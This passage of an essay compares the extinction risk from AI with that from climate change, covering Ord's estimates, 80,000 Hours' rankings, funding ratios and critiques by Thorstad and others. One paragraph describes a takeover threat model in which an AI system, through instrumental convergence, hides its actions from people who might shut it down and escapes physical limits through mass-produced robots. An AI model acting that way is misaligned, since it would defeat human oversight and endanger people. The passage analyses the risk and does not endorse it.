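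People on the other side may have self-interested motives too. Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google, and Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, expressing similar doubts about extinction. Both companies stand to lose if governments restrict advanced AI. If having an interest were enough to refute an opinion, it would refute the essay as well as Tallinn's remarks.

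A motive matters when an estimate depends on trust in the person who made it, as Ord's largely does. How much it matters depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI is as dangerous as Ord fears. An expert then warns of the danger, and the reader judges that the expert would be three times as likely to give this warning if the danger were real. The reader's estimate should rise to 1 in 4. If the reader then learns that the expert's salary depended on giving the warning, and that the expert would have given it whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the estimate should return to 1 in 10. It should not fall further, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. To lower the estimate below 1 in 10, a critic has to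 find fault with the argument about AI itself.

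## The view that AI should rank above climate change

Ord, MacAskill, Halstead and 80,000 Hours defend ranking AI first with much the same argument. In the order they usually give it, the steps are:

1. An event that ends humanity, or permanently ruins its prospects, is far worse than a disaster from which people recover.
2. Warming has physical limits, and much of the land would stay habitable even near those limits.
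3. An AI system more capable than people could act against attempts to stop it, so the harm it could do has no comparable limit.
4. Far less money and effort goes into making AI safe than into climate change.
5. So an extra person or an extra dollar usually does more good on AI.

Better evidence could overturn the claims about warming, AI and spending, but the claim about extinction is a moral one that no finding about the climate or AI could settle. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that extra work on AI makes catastrophe less likely.

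### Why extinction counts for so much

In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but vastly worse if we also count the people who would have lived later. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and at one generation a century, 100 million years would hold a million generations. By this reasoning, cutting the chance of extinction by 1 in 1,000 is worth as much as saving a thousand generations.

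MacAskill, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, helped coin the word "longtermism" for the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority. This view is milder than the one Torres attacks, which holds that the far future matters most. 80,000 Hours supports the milder view by arguing that if a child steps on broken glass left in a forest, the injury is just as bad whether it happens now or in a hundred years.

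Most people would agree, but the example isn't enough to support the argument. The child in the forest exists and gets hurt, whereas extinction means that future children never exist. Someone can think it is wrong to injure future people without thinking it is a loss if nobody is born.

### Why warming has limits and AI may not

The argument that warming has an upper limit starts with the supply of fossil fuel. The highest estimate 80,000 Hours found of how much people could ever extract is 2,860 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning roughly that much would raise carbon dioxide from its preindustrial level of 278 parts per million to about 2,000, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9°C of warming by 2100. If a disputed model of how clouds break up is right, warming could reach about 13°C, which 80,000 Hours treats as close to the worst possible case on a timescale too short for people to adapt.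 Outdoor work in the tropics would then be impossible for most of the year, but a large part of the Earth's land would remain habitable. Melting all the polar ice would raise the sea by about 80 metres and flood fifty major cities, but most land would stay dry.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas. He said that if astronomers found a planet with a third of the Earth's land, nobody would assume civilisation was impossible there.

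These limits come from models, which Ord trusts less than 80,000 Hours does. He could not rule out with much confidence a "moist greenhouse" effect, a milder form of the process that stripped Venus of its oceans, though he doesn't expect it to happen. It might add about 40°C. He also pointed out that nuclear weapons had existed for almost four decades before anyone thought of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun. His 1 in 1,000 estimate mainly allows for the possibility that climate change likewise has a deadly effect nobody has noticed.

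The case for concern about AI starts from why humans are in charge. Ord argues that this is because people think, communicate and work together better than other animals, so the future of orangutans depends on human choices. 80,000 Hours make the same point with chimpanzees, which are stronger than people but number fewer than 300,000 in the wild. If a machine could outthink humanity, people could end up in the same position as chimpanzees.

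Unlike a rising sea held back by a wall, an AI system with a long-term aim might change its plans to get around a defence. Almost any aim is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and controls more resources, a tendency researchers call instrumental convergence. This gives the system a reason to hide what it is doing from anyone who might shut it down, even if nobody gave it a hostile aim.

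Richards and colleagues proposed that AI is limited by its dependence on power stations and chip factories that people run. The 80,000 Hours guide includes a forecast of how that limit could disappear. Once AI could do most skilled work, companies would profit from giving it bodies. Converted car factories might make between 100 million and a billion humanoid robots a year, and those robots could build more chip factories. People would then have removed this limit themselves in pursuit of profit. But nobody has tested this forecast, and the lack of a known limit on harm does not make the harm likely.

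Ord later acknowledged that the scenario in his book does not directly apply to language models, because they are not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals). He expected people to turn them into agents, and AI companies are now doing so.

### From more likely to more urgent

80,000 Hours turns a ranking by probability into advice about what to work on by multiplying scale, neglectedness and solvability (which it also calls tractability). Neglectedness matters because people who join a field early take the easiest opportunities, so the 100,000th person to join will usually add less than the 100th.

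*Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* applied the method in 2024 and moved climate change out of the top category, placing it alongside global health. On scale, it noted that current policies pointed to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, down from about 3.9°C a decade earlier. On neglectedness, yearly climate finance had almost doubled since the previous assessment, to $1.265 trillion.

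Tractability favoured climate change, partly because some climate policies have clearly worked. German subsidies helped to cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. 80,000 Hours admit that progress on AI is much harder to measure and that there are "radical disagreements over what needs to be done". They judged that climate's advantage did not outweigh the other two factors, but they did not quantify it.

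### What each problem receives

The 80,000 Hours climate profile compares spending of over $640 billion a year on climate with $10 million to $50 million on reducing risks from AI. Both figures are years out of date. Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research organisation, reported that climate finance passed $2 trillion in 2024 and reached an estimated $2.1 trillion in 2025.

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists what the main donors and foundations give to AI safety. Its rows add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026, with a little double counting. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of AI safety and starts from only $0.22 billion for 2025.

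The ratio between the two problems depends enormously on what one counts:

| What the comparison counts | Climate | AI safety | Climate divided by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total climate spending against AI safety, older figures | Over $640 billion | $10–50 million | 13,000 to 64,000 |
| Total climate finance against AI safety grants, 2025 | $2.1 trillion | $0.55 billion | About 3,800 |
| Government and grant money only, rough recent figures | $100 billion | $1 billion | About 100 |
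| Philanthropy only, 2024 for climate and 2025 for AI | $6–10 billion | $0.55 billion | 11 to 18 |
| Philanthropy only, 2024 for climate and expected 2026 for AI | $6–10 billion | $1.8 billion | 3 to 6 |

The climate philanthropy figures and the comparison of government and grant money come from 80,000 Hours, which cautiously used an upper estimate for AI.

The largest ratios of climate spending to AI safety spending compare different kinds of money. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* counts investment by companies and households, and a company that builds a solar farm expects to earn its money back. The AI total consists of donations and leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety. The climate total of $2 trillion is also disputed. In *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, India asked the United Nations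 climate body to look more closely at its scope, method and data. Still, a solar farm cuts emissions whether or not its owner makes a profit, so counting only philanthropy understates how much climate work is already under way.

The choice of spending ratio greatly affects the comparison between climate and AI work. Tractability here means the share of a problem that a 1% rise in its funding would solve. If AI is 100 times the greater existential risk, as Ord estimates, and climate spending is 3,800 times AI spending, climate work would have to be more than 380,000 times as tractable as AI work for an extra dollar to do more good there. With the philanthropic ratio expected for 2026, the threshold falls to about 300 to 600. At that same ratio, a reader who thought the two risks equal would need a factor of only 3 to 6, which is easy to believe when climate work has tested solutions and people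 working on AI risk still disagree about what would help.

AI safety may not stay short of money either. In Chuzeville's model, yearly funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders become able to give away more of their wealth. The field could responsibly use only about $0.92 billion of that in the first year. Chuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, but if anything like it happens, an extra donation to AI safety will do much less good than it does now. An extra researcher might do more, since the field has only about 1,100 people.

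### What the defenders concede

All of these writers treat climate change as a serious problem. 80,000 Hours expects it to cause many millions of avoidable deaths. It wants more climate funding, citing the IPCC's call for three to six times the level at the time. It also tells people who already work on climate that their work is often very valuable.

They also concede that the ranking measures total welfare and leaves out justice, so it ignores the complaint that rich countries caused most of the damage and poor ones will suffer most of it. And they say it "wouldn't be an unreasonable view" to put climate change first because it makes other dangers worse, although they disagree.

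### If only people alive now count

Someone who rejects the moral premise can accept the same probabilities and reach a different ranking. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, and another has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a fifth of humanity. With 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths are 8 million from the first and 16 million from the second. A person who counts only the living should worry more about the second danger, while a longtermist should worry more about the first.

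Those numbers are invented, and Ord's figure for AI is so high that this reversal doesn't necessarily follow. 80,000 Hours point out that cutting the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. They compare this with R. Daniel Bressler's projection of 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if warming reaches 4.1°C, and 9 million if it stops at 2.4°C.

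But Ord's 1 in 10 includes outcomes that people survive, as well as catastrophes late in the century, when most of today's adults will have died of other causes. A person could therefore accept the figure and still put the chance that AI kills the people now alive far below 1 in 10.

Such a person might also prefer help that is nearly certain to work over a small chance of preventing something worse, or might give priority to the poorest. Climate policy suits both preferences because burning less fossil fuel has the immediate benefit of cleaner air. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that outdoor air pollution killed 4.72 million people in 2021. Fossil fuels caused only part of that pollution, but cutting their share would benefit people alive today even if every forecast of warming turned out to be wrong.

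### The dissent from within

Other critics accept that the far future matters enormously and still think the defenders neglect climate change. In *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously*, a writer who signs as Nir argues that warming could do lasting damage in three ways:

- It could feed on itself until much of the planet was uninhabitable.
- Even the likeliest amount of warming could lead to nuclear war, for instance if heat and water shortages destabilised India and Pakistan, and could leave governments too burdened or too angry with one another to cooperate against other dangers.
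- It could make life shorter and worse for a very large number of future people.

Nir thinks the chance of self-reinforcing warming is small, but argues that longtermists take small chances of extinction seriously elsewhere and should do so here. This demand for consistency is fair, though Ord arguably meets it already by putting the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000.

Readers objected more to the claim about war and cooperation. One said the same argument would apply to almost any social problem, since almost all of them weaken a government's ability to deal with other dangers. Nir replied that the effect is already visible in disputes over who should pay for climate damage. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he has difficulty with such arguments because the probabilities multiply. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that it would make extinction from a natural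 pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts that pandemic risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, so warming would add only about 1 in 22,000. The effect is much larger if warming worsens a danger that is already large, such as war between great powers, and Ord said he would welcome stronger examples.

The harm to quality of life from warming doesn't depend on extinction, but it looks small when longtermists add up total welfare. If warming made every life 1% worse for 100,000 years, the loss would equal about ten generations. A 1 in 10 chance of losing a million generations is an expected loss of 100,000 generations. Nir answers that longtermists should not be certain that only total welfare matters, and should give some weight to the view that improving the lives of people who will exist matters more than creating extra happy people. The broken-glass example does not address this distinction. However,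 Nir uses it only to choose between losses of similar size, so it does not help when one loss is 10,000 times the other.

Nir agrees that work on AI and engineered diseases is usually much more urgent than climate work, but objects to ranking particular projects by the problem they address, since the best climate project may beat a mediocre AI project. 80,000 Hours partly agree. They say that few researchers study how climate change interacts with other catastrophes, and that cars emit only about four times as much as cement but attract far more than four times the attention. Nir also wants longtermists to fund geoengineering, mainly meaning the removal of carbon from the air. 80,000 Hours recommend that too, though they warn against work on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

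## The view that neither estimate supports a ranking

Some critics reject both of Ord's figures. One group thinks he overstates the extinction danger from both climate change and AI. Another thinks nobody can put a meaningful number on either.

### The case that both figures are too high

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, spent three years at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which has ties to the movement he criticises. In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), a long series of blog posts, he takes numbers from Ord and others and asks what argument supports each one. On natural pandemics, for instance, he found that Ord describes plagues from which civilisation recovered, argues from the fossil record that extinction is unlikely, and settles on 1 in 10,000 without an argument for that figure. Thorstad thinks readers accept such numbers because they sound small. Probabilities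 can be far smaller, such as 1 in 10 billion, so 1 in 10,000 is a strong claim that needs defending.

Thorstad began with climate because the evidence there is best, and he compared Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 with Halstead's research. In the 2022 report *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead struggles to think of a plausible scenario in which people burn all the recoverable fossil fuels, since that would take both big advances in coal mining and a sharp slowdown in clean energy. He puts the chance of 4°C of warming on current policy at about 5%. According to *What The Most Detailed Report Ever Compiled On Existential Risks From Climate Change Found*, 19 experts vetted the report, which puts the odds of climate change killing everyone very near zero. Thorstad concluded that Ord's figure is much too high.

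One of Thorstad's readers replied that Halstead worked through scenarios, whereas Ord started from a prior, a general probability of human extinction held before looking at the details, and adjusted it. Unlike a scenario, a prior can allow for mechanisms nobody has thought of, so Halstead's result doesn't refute Ord's. But this defence makes Ord's figure less informative about climate. Ord does argue from the fossil record that natural causes have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction in a century. That limit covers all natural causes together, so it gives no reason to assign 1 in 1,000 to warming alone.

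Thorstad extends the criticism to AI. In *David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said that analysts have studied asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and warming and found that none is likely to end humanity. He said they have then come to worry more about dangers that are hard to study, a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". He thinks the estimate of AI risk should have fallen along with the others.

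Gibert compared this to checking a book of 50 sentences. If one sentence is false and the first 49 are true, the last must be false. Thorstad agreed, but said the inference needs independent evidence that one sentence is false. Nobody has independent evidence that the total risk this century is high, so each danger that turns out to be small should lower the estimate of the total.

That is right about the total, but it doesn't follow that the AI figure should fall, unless AI has something in common with the dangers already examined. The rarity of asteroids has no bearing on whether people can control a machine. Thorstad suggests two links. The first is that humans are numerous, spread out and hard to kill by any means. The second is that people in the same circles have raised false alarms before, notably about self-replicating nanotechnology. The first link is weaker if an AI system could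 pursue survivors, which an asteroid can't do. On the second, Thorstad himself credits effective altruists with showing that nuclear war probably would not kill everyone, which people who always exaggerated would be unlikely to have done.

### What follows if both figures fall

If both figures fall by the same factor, the order stays the same. For climate change to rank first, the AI figure has to fall more than 100 times as far as the climate figure:

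| Assumption | Climate | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | AI higher by 100 |
| Both a hundred times too high | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | AI higher by 100 |
| Climate a hundred times too high, AI ten thousand times | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Tie |
| Ord's climate figure, Thorstad's AI figure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 | Climate higher by 5,000 |

Thorstad gave the last AI figure in a review of Joseph Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power, a subject he returned to in a 2026 paper. If that figure is right, climate change ranks first unless Ord's climate figure is more than 5,000 times too high. But Thorstad's AI figure is hard to reconcile with his remark that he would put total existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or roughly 1 in 600. Nearly all of that risk would have to come from something other than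 AI, and he told Pierson and Gibert that he doubts every other candidate they discussed. He was reluctant to give a total at all, so it would be unwise to rely on either number.

Very low figures also make the ranking less important. A 1 in 5 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 1,600 expected deaths. Anyone who counts only people alive today would then rank the two dangers by the harm they do short of extinction.

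### Values inside the definition

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, object to the method behind such tables. In *Democratising Risk* (2024), they argue that the best-known work on existential risk depends on a particular set of moral views: that humanity should develop into something beyond its present form, that more happy lives are always better, and that the far future outweighs the present.

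These views affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the most control over nature that is feasible. By this definition, people who lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as they would have if a nuclear war had killed them all. A permanent ban on advanced AI might count as one too. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this strange, and cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They accept that an unpopular view may still be true.

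Their remedy is to study extinction and catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. Existential risk figures would then no longer be accepted as neutral measurements, but people could still compare AI and climate change by how likely each is to kill everyone.

Cremer and Kemp also criticise models that take one threat at a time. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* argues that asking which risk is biggest only makes sense if the risks are roughly independent. Suppose drought leads to a war, the war leads a government to deploy an unsafe AI system, and the system kills everyone. If this chain has a 1 in 1,000 chance, preventing either the drought or the AI system would remove all of that risk. Anyone compiling a table with one row for each threat would have to count the chain twice or pick a row arbitrarily.

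The 80,000 Hours climate profile does rank the two risks. A reader quoted in *Climate change problem profile*, a forum discussion of it, questioned its claim that working on "upstream issues" matters less than tackling the other dangers directly. The reader was right to ask for an argument, since the claim depends on which step in the causal chain is easiest to prevent. Even so, the two dangers would be equal only if nearly all of the AI risk came through causal chains it shares with climate change. Ord guessed that the strain of climate change adds about a tenth.

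Expected value, the third target, is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. The estimates of future population that Cremer and Kemp collect run from 10¹⁶ people, if humanity stays on Earth, to 10⁵⁸ simulated minds spread through space. Cutting extinction risk by one in a trillion would save an expected 10,000 lives on the lowest estimate and 10⁴⁶ on the highest. An analyst can therefore justify almost any sacrifice by assuming a large enough future population. But extinction would lose the same future population whether AI or climate change caused it, so the size of that population cancels out when comparing the two. It matters when comparing either kind of extinction with a famine or flood from which people would recover.

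### Whether the AI number has any basis

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, deriving it from a theory, or pointing to a record of good judgement. They argue that none of these methods works for extinction from AI.

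Car insurers can estimate risk by counting accidents among similar drivers. For AI, people have tried counting extinct animals, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers extending a trend line from the deaths AI has caused so far. This would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current AI, which is not what people are worried about.

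Researchers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain, but those estimates don't bear on whether people could control the machine.

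The only remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and by no more than one percentage point. Random variation in their scores swamps this difference, so showing with 95% confidence which one is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

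These huge numbers come from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. If the cautious forecaster judged a thousand events that each had a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the forecasts would imply that about ten would happen. Only about one would, making the exaggeration obvious. So researchers could test forecasters on rare events, but they do not have a thousand events that resemble losing control of AI. The argument about judgement therefore depends on the argument about past cases.

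Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens, which encourages forecasters to give higher estimates. They mention reasons for underestimation too, but set them aside because governments should have to justify restricting people's freedom. That principle is sensible for government, but it gives no reason to believe that the true risk is low.

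The climate figure does only somewhat better on the same tests, because the good record of temperature forecasts does not extend to forecasts of extinction. One reader of the essay pointed out an advantage for climate. Scientists can describe a world that does nothing to cut emissions, then compare policies against it. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. It is therefore unclear how much safety work someone is assuming when they give a probability of AI catastrophe.

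Another reader objected that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. The reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk.

### Whether anyone can avoid ranking

Defenders of forecasting reply to the critics that anyone who allocates money or attention ranks the dangers implicitly. For example, a foundation with $10 million and two good applications, one for climate work and one for AI safety, has to choose how to divide the money, even if it chooses an equal split. The defenders argue that it is better to write the probabilities down, where other people can challenge them.

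The foundation has to rank the two grants, but it can do so without ranking the two dangers. It might fund the climate work because it is confident the money will cut emissions, while having no opinion about whether either danger could cause extinction. Its choice shows only which grant it thinks is better overall, taking into account how much the money will achieve and whom it will help.

Thorstad takes roughly this position. He asked Pierson and Gibert to imagine a rich foundation in the 1930s that locks its granaries during the Depression to save the money for future people, without knowing what would help them. Pierson answered that a foundation that prevented the Second World War would have done enormous good. Thorstad doubted that anyone at the time would have foreseen the war and known how to stop it. His argument supports spending on what demonstrably works. It does not depend on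 a probability of extinction, but it still relies on an estimate that speculative work has poor odds of success.

Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at governments and accept that forecasts may help private decision makers, so it doesn't rule out 80,000 Hours using them in career advice. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. This works for measures that require little sacrifice, but not for one such as halting AI development, which would be a terrible mistake if the risk were negligible and might be essential if it were high.

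A commenter on the cognitive scientist Marcus's newsletter suggests deciding first how high the risk would have to be to justify a given measure. Suppose a government would halt AI development if the chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 100. It wouldn't need to know whether the chance is 1 in 30 or 3 in 10, the ends of Ord's range, because both are above the threshold, but it would need to know whether Ord or Thorstad is closer to the truth.

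### Intervals and rough magnitudes

Thorstad prefers intervals to precise probabilities when uncertainty is wide. For the distant future he points to scenario planning, which governments and oil companies use to think through possible futures without assigning odds. Ranking by intervals works only if the intervals don't overlap. The climate figures in Ord, 80,000 Hours and Pamlin and Armstrong run from under 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Almost all of that range lies within the range of AI figures, which run from Thorstad's 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2. Ord can rank the two dangers by orders of magnitude because his ranges don't overlap, but someone who doesn't know which estimator to trust can't rank them this way.

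*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability but also ask for two other numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't, and the gap between the two measures ignorance. Lohn's example is a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, and the Plausibility is 4/6 because all three unseen sides might have stars.

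A single probability doesn't show that gap. An expert who puts AI extinction at 25% might have evidence that fixes the odds at exactly 25%, or might have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn shows that a worried group and a sceptical group could have the same Belief when their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

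The method also has problems when it combines experts' judgements. If two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe and the rest of their judgement is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, their combined Belief is 3 or 4%, depending on the rule used. Lohn warns policymakers to be as sceptical of these numbers as they are of probabilities.

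Suppose, for illustration, that the Belief in extinction is 1 in 2,000 for climate change and 1 in 10,000 for AI, while the Plausibility is 10% for climate change, because scientists have ruled out so much, and 90% for AI. Climate change then ranks first by Belief, but AI ranks first by Plausibility. Critics who ask for evidence of a mechanism are close to ranking by Belief, which would keep a new danger low on the list until evidence appeared, perhaps too late. Ranking by Plausibility would put a danger that nobody knew anything about at the top, with a score of 100%.

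## Why evidence of harm is not evidence of extinction

Nir opens *Longtermists should take climate change very seriously* by saying that climate change is likely to kill a lot of people and "unlikely to kill all people". Defenders of Ord's ranking use that distinction in their main reply to the charge of a double standard. They say nearly all the evidence about climate change supports the claim that many people will die and has almost no bearing on whether everyone will.

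### Updating on harm

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the same measure that showed earlier how far an expert's warning should move a reader.

Mass harm from floods, famines and heat is only weak evidence that climate change will eventually cause extinction, because ordinary climate science predicts such harm even if humanity survives. Warming that ended in extinction would almost certainly cause mass harm first, so the probability of mass harm in that case can be set at 1.0. If the probability is 0.98 when humanity survives, the likelihood ratio is 1.0 divided by 0.98, or about 1.02. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 10,000 on extinction would then end with odds of 1 to 9,800.

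Those inputs are invented, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot. If mass harm had a 50% chance in a world where humanity survives, the ratio would be 2 and the odds would become 1 to 5,000. To bring climate change up to Ord's 1 in 10 for AI, the ratio would have to be about 1,100. Mass harm would then need a probability below 1 in 1,000 in a world where humanity survives, and nobody in this dispute believes that. Scientists forecast the harm from physics that has nothing to do with extinction, so the more reliable their forecasts are, the less we can learn about extinction when they come true.

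Applying the ratio again for every new flood would be a mistake, because the floods aren't independent pieces of evidence. Anyone who already knows the planet is warming expects the next flood under either hypothesis. Counting a hundred floods separately at 1.02 each would wrongly multiply the odds by about 7.5, to roughly 1 to 1,300.

### Malaria and the asteroid

Malaria kills vast numbers of people and doctors understand it well, but it poses no threat of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that a disease could cause extinction only if it reached nearly everyone and killed or sterilized an extremely high share of them. Malaria depends on mosquitoes that can't live in much of the world, and most people who catch it recover. A more accurate death toll would not change either fact. Much deadlier outbreaks have not caused extinction either. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases carried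 by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but descendants of that population still live there.

No giant asteroid has killed anyone in recorded history, but one about ten kilometres across hit the Earth 66 million years ago and is the leading explanation for a mass extinction that wiped out more than three-quarters of species. The geological record is therefore direct evidence about whether an impact can kill living things everywhere. It doesn't establish whether humans would die out, because they can store food and plan ahead, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars think part of humanity would survive.

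If past harm were the right guide to extinction risk, malaria would rank above asteroids. A critic may reply that the double-standard argument was about attention and money, and that malaria deserves far more of both than asteroids do. That is a reasonable view about funding, but a critic who takes it is no longer objecting to Ord's probabilities.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, keep consequence, likelihood and evidence apart. Their findings on three of the dangers they studied were:

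| Danger | Most serious consequence | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid (about 3 km across) | Damage to the global ecosystem, possibly the extinction of humans | About once in 10 million years | Geological record of impacts; observations of nearby objects |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damage to ecosystems | 2°C of warming likely; more than 4°C under 1% | Observed changes and robust near-term temperature forecasts; much less certainty about tipping points |
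| AI | Worsening of other catastrophic risks; possible human disempowerment | Deeply uncertain | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

The asteroid has the clearest evidence of power to cause extinction, but only a tiny chance of arriving this century.

### What would count as evidence of extinction

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into three steps and multiply their probabilities:

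p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that a danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents any lasting recovery. Evidence of harm mostly concerns c. Suppose that for climate change c is 0.98, g is 0.1 and e is 0.001. If the catastrophe becomes certain, c rises to 1 while e stays at 0.001, and p rises by about 2%, the same small change as in the first example.

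To raise e, someone would need evidence of a mechanism with all of these properties:

- It reaches every refuge. People live on remote islands, serve on submarines and belong to isolated groups that outsiders rarely meet. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors think it would take extraordinary bad luck for a disaster to reach them all by chance. It would have to be everywhere, travel with people as a virus does, or involve someone hunting survivors down.
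- It outlasts stored food. Some people have several years' supply, so the loss of one or two harvests would not be enough.
- It defeats adaptation. Survivors would move, change what they grow and build shelters, and the danger would have to remain deadly anyway.

A disaster could also cause extinction slowly, by leaving survivors who have too few children or who have lost some ability they will need in a later emergency. Evidence for that would be harder to find, because the process might take thousands of years.

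Whether warming could meet these conditions depends on heat, food and tipping points at temperatures far above today's. 80,000 Hours examined the possible physical routes and thinks warming almost certainly could not meet them. Someone who disagrees has to dispute its conclusions about those routes. The number of people floods have already killed doesn't support either side.

### Where harm carries more information

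One objection is that if rich countries struggle after a little over one degree of warming, they may be much more fragile than the models assume. This is a better argument than pointing to harm alone, because it relies on harm that is worse than expected. Suppose such a result has a probability of 0.6 if climate change will end in extinction and 0.2 if it won't. The result is then three times as likely if extinction is coming, so it raises odds of 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 3,300, which is a real change but still far below 1 in 10.

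To be evidence of extinction risk, a weakness must also threaten the people who would otherwise survive longest. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a warning by the astronomer Martin Rees that broken supply chains would quickly make cities uninhabitable, but the last survivors of a catastrophe would probably be people who don't depend on those supply chains. Evidence of successful adaptation counts too. Tokyo survived when parts of it sank during the twentieth century, which 80,000 Hours describe as equivalent to about four metres of sea-level rise.

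Another objection is that damage may grow faster than warming, so today's losses are a poor guide to future ones. Suppose one model makes damage proportional to the square of the warming and another to its sixth power, and both match the losses at 1.5°C. At 6°C, the first predicts 16 times those losses and the second 4,096 times. The objection is correct, but it also weakens the critics' evidence. If today's harm fits both models equally well, it can't show which is right, and anyone who expects the steeper curve needs evidence of how damage grows at higher temperatures.

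Harm can also set off other disasters. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors give the small-scale example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two planes that happened only because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that the asteroid of 66 million years ago struck a world already under stress from huge volcanic eruptions.

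The most serious objection is that climate harm could lead to extinction through its knock-on effects. But someone who already expects mass harm should have included those effects in their starting odds. Showing that those odds are too low requires evidence about the links between harm and extinction, such as how often drought pushes nuclear-armed states towards war. Observing more drought confirms only the first step. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that extinction remains "a very high bar" even for several disasters together. One reader of Nir's essay went further and called extinction from climate change "much more speculative" than extinction from engineered diseases or AI, partly because the political effects of warming are so hard to predict. Critics usually make the opposite complaint, that AI risk is the more speculative one. The reader's comment is fair about climate change, but it isn't evidence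 that AI could cause extinction.

### The same rule applied to AI

AI's present harms, such as fraud and biased decisions, are weak evidence that AI could cause human extinction, because they would happen whether or not a later system could kill everyone. Floods and heatwaves are about equally weak evidence that climate change could cause extinction.

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against extinction. If AI is going to destroy humanity this century, there was still perhaps a 95% chance that it would not have done so by now, compared with 100% if it isn't. This evidence would lower Ord's estimate only from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 10.5.

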